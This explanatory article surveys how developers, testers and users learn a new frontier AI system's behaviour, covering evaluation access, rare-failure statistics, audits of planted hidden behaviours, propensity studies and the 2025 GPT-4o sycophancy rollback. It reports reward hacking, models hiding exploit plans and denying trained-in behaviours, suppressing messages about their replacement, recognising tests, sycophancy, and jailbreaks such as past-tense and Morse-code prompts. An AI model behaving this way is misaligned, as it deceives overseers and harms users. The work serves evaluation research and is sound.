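# How actors learn the behaviour of a newly released frontier AI system

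## What there is to learn about a new AI system, and who can learn it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable at the time of its release. It writes text and computer code, answers questions, interprets images and, as an agent, carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI builds the GPT models and the ChatGPT service, Anthropic builds Claude, Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download. When a company releases a new system, outsiders know little about what it can do or how it tends to act, and the company itself knows only some of this.

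People have to act before that gap closes. Users decide whether to trust the system with their work, rivals estimate how far they have fallen behind, and governments ask whether it makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. In game theory, private information is what one party knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. A developer has a good deal of it about a new system, such as test results, training records and months of use by its own staff. But the textbook case assumes that each party knows its own strength, and AI developers often do not know how capable their systems are.

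### Capability, disposition and safeguard

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. Disposition, which much of the literature calls propensity, is how a system tends to act in a given kind of situation, regardless of what it can do. A safeguard is a measure inside or around a model that blocks some uses, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs.

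A locksmith's ability to open almost any front door in town is a capability. Whether he would open one for a stranger who cannot show that she lives there is a matter of disposition. His employer's rule that he must see an identity card before he touches the lock is a safeguard. A customer who watches him free a jammed door in two minutes learns about his skill but not his scruples. Ten years without a complaint suggest that he is scrupulous or that the employer's rule works, but they don't show whether he could open a safe.

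When an AI system declines to explain how to break into a computer network, it may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The user sees much the same screen in each case, so a refusal does not establish that the system lacks the knowledge. The difference shows when someone gets round the filter. Proof that a system can complete a task is also weak evidence of when it will attempt it, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

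Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. For capability they start from a standard model in psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A disposition needs two limits, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little:

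P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the disposition, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A sets the curve's maximum to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

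Across six families of language models, capability and disposition together predicted success better than either did alone. The experiment used easy multiple-choice questions and pushed the models towards one tendency or its opposite, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for how released products behave. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), describes how testers can shift a system along a scale between opposite tendencies using only written instructions, so a disposition measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

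Testers can underestimate a system's capabilities if their elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort they use to bring out a capability) is weak. A similar problem arose when Google DeepMind argued from tests that its models lacked the awareness of their own situation that they would need to scheme against their developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that a model might fail those tests because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. The review found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours in the test suite, but only weak support for the broad claim that they lack the awareness.

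### Why the developer cannot read behaviour off the training

A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that a developer writes line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output scores well on a mathematical objective. At first the objective is usually to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Later, training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

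The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why the training process is a poor guide to the resulting model's behaviour. The training objective captures only part of what the developer wants. Training to refuse harmful requests may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, such as prompts in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Researchers also cannot reliably trace an output back through the weights to its cause.

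Reward hacking makes a new system's behaviour harder to learn. A system reward hacks when it scores well on a task by exploiting how the task is graded, without doing what the developer intended. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes a system that found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid plans to exploit the scoring, it learned to obscure them.

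OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case in unusual detail. From GPT-5.1 in November 2025 onwards, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its language and found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT since the launch. It found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.4. A reward designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", but the habit also spread to answers without it. Although OpenAI had designed the reward and held every record of the training, it still learned what the reward had done from its effects.

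### The product and the stages of its release

Outsiders usually use a model as part of a product with several components. The checkpoint is a single saved version of the model, and checkpoints under the same model name can differ in ability. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task. The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to set tone and rules. Safeguards block some uses. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

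The goblin habit shows how much an AI system's behaviour depends on its parts. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit ended up in its weights. OpenAI countered it in Codex, its programming tool, with a written instruction to the model, but also published a command that launches Codex without that instruction. Two users of the same model could therefore see different behaviour.

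Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Staff may use a different configuration from the one customers later receive, so the developer's longest experience may be with a configuration it doesn't sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer gets, such as reading the company's private code or starting training runs. Outsiders learn little about this internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to state which tasks these models perform, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert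 reviews.

Outside testing comes next, if the developer allows it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time testers can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. But if testers have longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the checkpoint they test may differ from the one customers receive.

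A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

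Some developers then open a limited preview to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Those organisations can use the model directly, while everyone else depends on their accounts and the developer's. At general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, and the developer publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests and behaviour. If the developer releases open weights, anyone may download, run and modify the model's parameters, and the developer cannot recall them.

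Developers retrain models on new data, alter the harness and rewrite the system prompt without changing the product's name. An outsider who wants to repeat an earlier test needs the same version, which the developer may have replaced.

### Who can observe what

Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them see all of the internals and retrain the model as they like.

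| Actor | What it can observe | What usually stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own conversations and how the answers held up | Other people's conversations; which checkpoint and system prompt they had |
| Rivals | Answers to their own queries; with open weights, the whole model on their own machines | Training records and internal tests; for closed models, the weights |
| Government testers | The model before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Most training records; usage at scale |
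| Independent evaluators | The public product, and whatever early access, chains of thought or documents the developer grants | Usually the model's internals; usage at scale |
| Developer | Logs, training records, internals, every checkpoint, usage at scale | What others do with open weights; situations that have not yet come up |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two bodies non-public versions of their safety filters. Government teams found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, among other faults. The companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards.

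Access still varies between developers. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which examined whether models would sabotage safety research, the institute could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that independent evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. Sometimes the developer gives them an assurance instead of data. For example, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

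Rivals can use a model's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A rival can thus acquire part of a capability without access to the stronger model's weights.

### The main kinds of evidence

System cards come out early and contain more detail than any outsider can collect at that point, but they are the developer's account of its own product. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on outside access that results with the safeguards switched on can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

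Benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks that allow comparison across models. Their scores mislead if the questions have leaked into the training data, if multiple-choice formats reward shortcuts, or if all the leading models already score near the top. One remedy is to keep the questions secret, though outsiders then cannot check them. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US institute, because models overfit to widely circulated tests, its policy head told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The results also showed that models answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

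Some models also show signs of recognising a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models as robot controllers in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is a correlation, and in one episode the model carried out the hazardous instruction even though it had described the scene as a simulated evaluation in its reasoning. In UK AISI's case study, models did little better than chance when asked to tell the institute's test transcripts from records of real programming work. Test recognition may therefore affect realistic tests less, though the institute still counts it among the limits of its results.

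In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, they can adapt to the system they are testing. But the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds of attack they run. If one team finds nothing, another might still find failures. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

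Wide use of a model produces situations that no tester would think of, and for closed models only the developer sees most of that use. Someone still has to know what to look for. OpenAI counted uses of the word "goblin" in its logs because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for it to be added to the list of words to check.

Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss because they show what a system did with real tools and real consequences. But this evidence is available only after the damage is done, and a single incident doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Few incidents reach the public record in any systematic way, and Bengio and colleagues cite the lack of incident reporting as one reason nobody can say how well current precautions work.

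### Behaviour that comes to light after deployment

Both international reports treat discovery after release as common. Song and colleagues write that unexpected dispositions, capabilities and limitations often emerge after developers have built and deployed a system. They give the example of a model that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a behaviour nobody noticed until after the model's release. They add that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

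Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that results before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards. They cite a study in which models retrained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. In another study, medical models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

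In the first study, researchers found the errors by testing, though the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests for finding them. The report's inference that some harms surface only in deployment therefore goes further than the study does. Testers could also have found the Morse-code fault if they had thought to try it. Other behaviour is so rare that no tester could run enough trials before release to observe it. Better tests would help find the first kind of fault, but only long use or very large samples would help find such rare behaviour.

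Bengio and colleagues judge that testing before release has also become harder since January 2025, as more models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They say this leaves governments with an evidence dilemma, because early measures may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Song and colleagues think warnings from whoever finds a danger first could shorten the wait. A company or country that finds a global risk of misuse in a new system may have its own reasons to warn others, although the methods that brought out the dangerous capability may be too sensitive to share.

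## How much testing it takes to find a rare behaviour

Many test runs without any misbehaviour show that it is rare, but don't rule it out. Testers can calculate an upper limit on how common it could be if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Tests of AI systems seldom meet either condition, and popular products have so many users that even a very low limit allows many failures.

### The rule of three

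Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations. A single test then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p at which a clean result would have a probability below 5%. The limit is the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

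Taking the logarithm of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no case of a side effect. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For a product that handles one billion queries a day, that would mean up to 300,000 failures a day.

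The true rate may be just under the limit, far lower, or zero, and the tests cannot show which. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, as many queries as its users send in three days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and 59% of the time on the larger AdvBench. It takes almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest benchmark in the review has 2,100. Such benchmarks can reveal a failure rate of 1% but often miss a rate of 0.1%.

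### What breaks the rule

The rule applies to independent tests, but large test sets often consist of many versions of a few ideas. If 10,000 prompts are 100 requests in 100 wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the testers have only 100 independent tests. The upper limit on the behaviour's rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%. In practice a model treats similar prompts partly alike, so the true limit is between these two figures, and testers rarely know where.

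A single answer is also weak evidence of how a model usually responds to a prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request one time and comply the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, so a tester who asked only once would have misjudged about one prompt in 13.

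Differences between testers and users can cause larger errors. The rule's limit applies only to the kinds of conversation the testers sampled. If one real conversation in 1,000 involves a situation no tester thought of, and the model fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is 0.05%, or 500,000 failures a day at a billion queries. Ten million more tests of the old kind would not reveal any of them. The bomb-building instructions in Morse code were a failure of this type. Changing the harness can also alter results, as a later section shows with measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Testers also count only the failures they have decided to look for, which was part of the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, discussed in the next section.

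OpenAI tries to reduce the mismatch with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes conversations that users had with earlier models, removes the last answer, has the new model write another, and grades it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* treats the share of bad answers as a forecast of the rate after release, which OpenAI can later check against real use. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

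Replaying conversations makes tests more realistic but does not make rare events easier to find. If OpenAI replays 100,000 conversations without a failure, by the rule of three there could still be up to 30,000 failures in a day of a billion queries. OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better for risks that are rare but severe, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of the method.

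Outsiders also lack access to users' private conversations. OpenAI tested whether public conversations could replace them by replaying about 100,000 from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share, with five of its models. OpenAI warns that people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive uses, and that the way people use AI has changed since those chats were shared.

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to judge transcripts. The models rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation in 76% to 89% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the researchers asked the question outright, these figures are closer to an upper limit on what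 models notice unprompted, and a model that notices a test may not act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But OpenAI writes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Running more tests lowers the limit of 3/n but does not reduce any difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use.

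### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to get more information out of each test. They measure how likely a query is to produce the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. A tester may see nothing but refusals from two queries, even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 10 billion. The first is a near miss, and near misses help predict what will happen when many more people use the model.

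Testers can measure this probability in two ways. The first is to send the same query hundreds of times and count the bad answers. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but it is expensive. The second is to choose one specific harmful answer in advance and use the probabilities the model assigns to each next word to calculate how likely it is to write exactly that answer. This is cheaper because it takes a single pass through the model, but it requires grey-box access and ignores every other wording of the same harmful content.

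The forecast focuses on the highest elicitation probabilities, because the riskiest queries account for much of the danger. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as testers try more queries. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though nobody had seen it in the first 1,000 queries.

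In the paper's notation, each query with elicitation probability p gets a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score:

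ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail produces this line. They justify the choice by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel distribution but does not prove that it applies, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

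From the individual probabilities they also calculate the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of seeing at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

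To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of a range of requests for dangerous information. They used a small group of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger group, then measured it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sizes, that figure was 72%. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts missed by more than three powers of ten on average.

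Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they reassure a developer who should worry. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average and spread of all the scores.

Most of those results came from the low-compute measurement, which uses one fixed answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled up to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. For some topics, no query in the small test set produced such an answer more than half the time, but at least one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of cases, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning in the rest.

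The method has not solved the problem of scale. A line drawn through ten data points is unstable, and a small test set may contain no queries from the extreme tail. The large groups in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but could not check, because that would have taken millions to billions of queries. They also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lists as limitations this need to know the distribution of users' queries and the reliance on one fixed answer.

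A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), keeps the forecasting method fixed and instead trains the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This would help a developer, but outsiders cannot retrain a closed model.

### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

Forecasting requires testers to know which behaviour to count. With a new system they often do not, and nobody can say how many behaviours an audit has missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting behaviours in models and measuring how often an investigator found them.

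The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, one invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations that display it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by showing them good denials or by also penalising confessions. Using all four combinations of training for each behaviour produced 56 models.

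The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that there was something to find but not what it was. It questioned the model for a fixed time and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and each set of tools.

The investigating agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model and set its instructions, which is roughly the access an ordinary user has. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of text openings, the target model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, and the agent read the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

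Access to internals helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, it was almost four percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone. One of the tools, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

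For some behaviours the internal tools made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. This rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can label. It showed features related to AI governance, and the investigator followed up with questions about policy. But with the best tools that did not use internals, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 runs.

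None of the internal tools helped with a behaviour the researchers call "Contextual Optimism". A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. If no tester claimed to work at Anthropic, ten thousand tests that found nothing would be very weak evidence that a model lacks the behaviour. Three of the internal tools analysed the model's activity on 50 general questions, which may not have triggered the behaviour. The investigator succeeded when it had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they were from Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training.

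The investigator often saw relevant evidence but still failed to identify the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, so it missed the cheating.

These success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how an audit of a real frontier model would go. Ten guesses are generous, and planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than those that emerge from ordinary training. But a more capable investigator might have used the tools better. In an earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

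### When testers have to provoke the behaviour

If testers repeatedly rewrite a scenario until a model deletes a message or resists a shutdown, the result may reflect the scenario more than the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges this criticism. It accepts that it is unclear how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and that a model may delete material only because it misunderstood its instructions.

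The institute's own researchers ran into the problem in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of "unsanctioned behaviour", their term for actions that break norms or go against what people intended. They typically saw none in the first versions of their tests, so they had to change the tests until some appeared. They explain how changing tests in this way can mislead.

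Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs whatever the scenario, and testers try 50 versions of a story in which someone threatens to replace it, with 20 runs each. At least one version will almost certainly show two or more failures by chance, a rate of at least 10%. If the testers then remove the threat from that version and run it again, the rate will probably drop back towards 2%, making it look as if the threat had caused the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis.

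The researchers studied what makes a model misbehave more, rather than how often it misbehaves. They built 11 environments and varied 12 features of each independently. In one environment, the model picks out the workplace chat messages that a chief executive should see, and it can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system that pursues its own goals. Examples are a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for, a threat to replace it, and human review of its actions. The other six, which included the date and explicit instructions to avoid misconduct, served as a comparison. When the researchers rewrote a scenario to bring out more misbehaviour, they judged the change on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, so a rewrite could not easily favour the version with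 a threat of replacement over the version without it.

They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a statistical model in which every feature adds to or subtracts from the odds of misbehaviour:

ln(odds) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, the values of c measure their effects, and b is the starting level for a given model and environment. Using odds makes changes in rare and common behaviour comparable. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds.

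Giving the model a goal, or setting its goal against the aims of the people in the scenario, raised the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Where these two features had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. That consistency would be unlikely if each case were only an accident of one carefully tuned scenario. For most models, the strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of the behaviour that the 12 features could explain, although a different choice of features would have given a different split. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models carefully weigh consequences.

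The institute concludes in its summary that earlier one-off cases were partly a sign of genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious, and one of its results shows why. In one environment, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless their goals conflicted with the user's, and this difference was one of the largest effects in the study. But the transcripts showed that they often held the email back to ask the user for clarification, as a careful human assistant might.

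The study therefore does more to show that the behaviour isn't accidental than to show how common it is. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well findings from scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour apply to more natural ones. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the possibility of being in a test also came up most often with the newest Claude models.

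## Users: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and a trial with software developers

Ordinary users see how a system behaves in real use, and a popular product has more users than any tester could recruit. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed within days that an update had made it flatter them, a change OpenAI's tests had missed. But in a trial METR ran that spring, experienced programmers misjudged whether AI tools were saving them time.

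### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Since launching the model in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The company expected the next one to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. It later explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

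OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. It praised them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

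A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and that OpenAI did not properly explain how the model changed from day to day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying case, credited to Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

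OpenAI's post of 29 April confirmed the behaviour, five days after the rollout began. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a change in the system prompt that outsiders suspected was the cause. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first post relatively thin. OpenAI did not explain in detail how training had produced the behaviour until 2 May, and it called that explanation an early assessment. Users had found the fault without help, but they had no access to the training records that could explain it.

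### Why the tests passed the update

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic still.

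Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge their answers instead of improving the answers. By this description, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking in which the user is the grader.

Before release, OpenAI ran the updated model through fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, but a sycophantic model can also harm users who have no bad intent. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the rule of three applies only to failures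 that testers count.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one. It compared the two groups' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. The users with the new model seemed to like it.

This result was weaker evidence than it looked. If training rewards a model for earning a thumbs-up, more thumbs-up in the A/B test may show only that the training worked. Short tests also miss reactions that build up over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first and later find them annoying, and OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. An average can also hide a large minority. If 70% of 500 million weekly users prefer a flattering model, it wins the A/B test even if the other 150 million can't stand it.

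OpenAI's expert testers came closest to finding the problem. These employees talk to each new model and judge whether it responds as it should. Some said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to this vague unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

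### What OpenAI changed, and how to measure sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes did not end surprises about tone; the goblin habit began about six months later.

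Sycophancy is harder to measure than skill at arithmetic, because the user is often right and agreement is then the correct answer. A tester can ask the same question twice and change only the opinion that the user expresses. If the model's answer changes to match that opinion, the model is deferring to the user. But this test detects sycophancy only on questions with a checkable answer. It reveals little about whether a model should encourage someone to leave a job or stop speaking to a relative, because testers first have to agree on what good advice would be.

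Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the extra errors made by models that researchers had retrained to sound warm. A developer that adjusts a model's tone therefore has to test its accuracy again, using conversations in which the user is upset or mistaken.

### A trial with experienced developers

Users can see flattery in a single answer, but they can't directly observe whether a tool saves them time, because they never see how long the same work would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' beliefs about whether AI saved them time with its measured effect.

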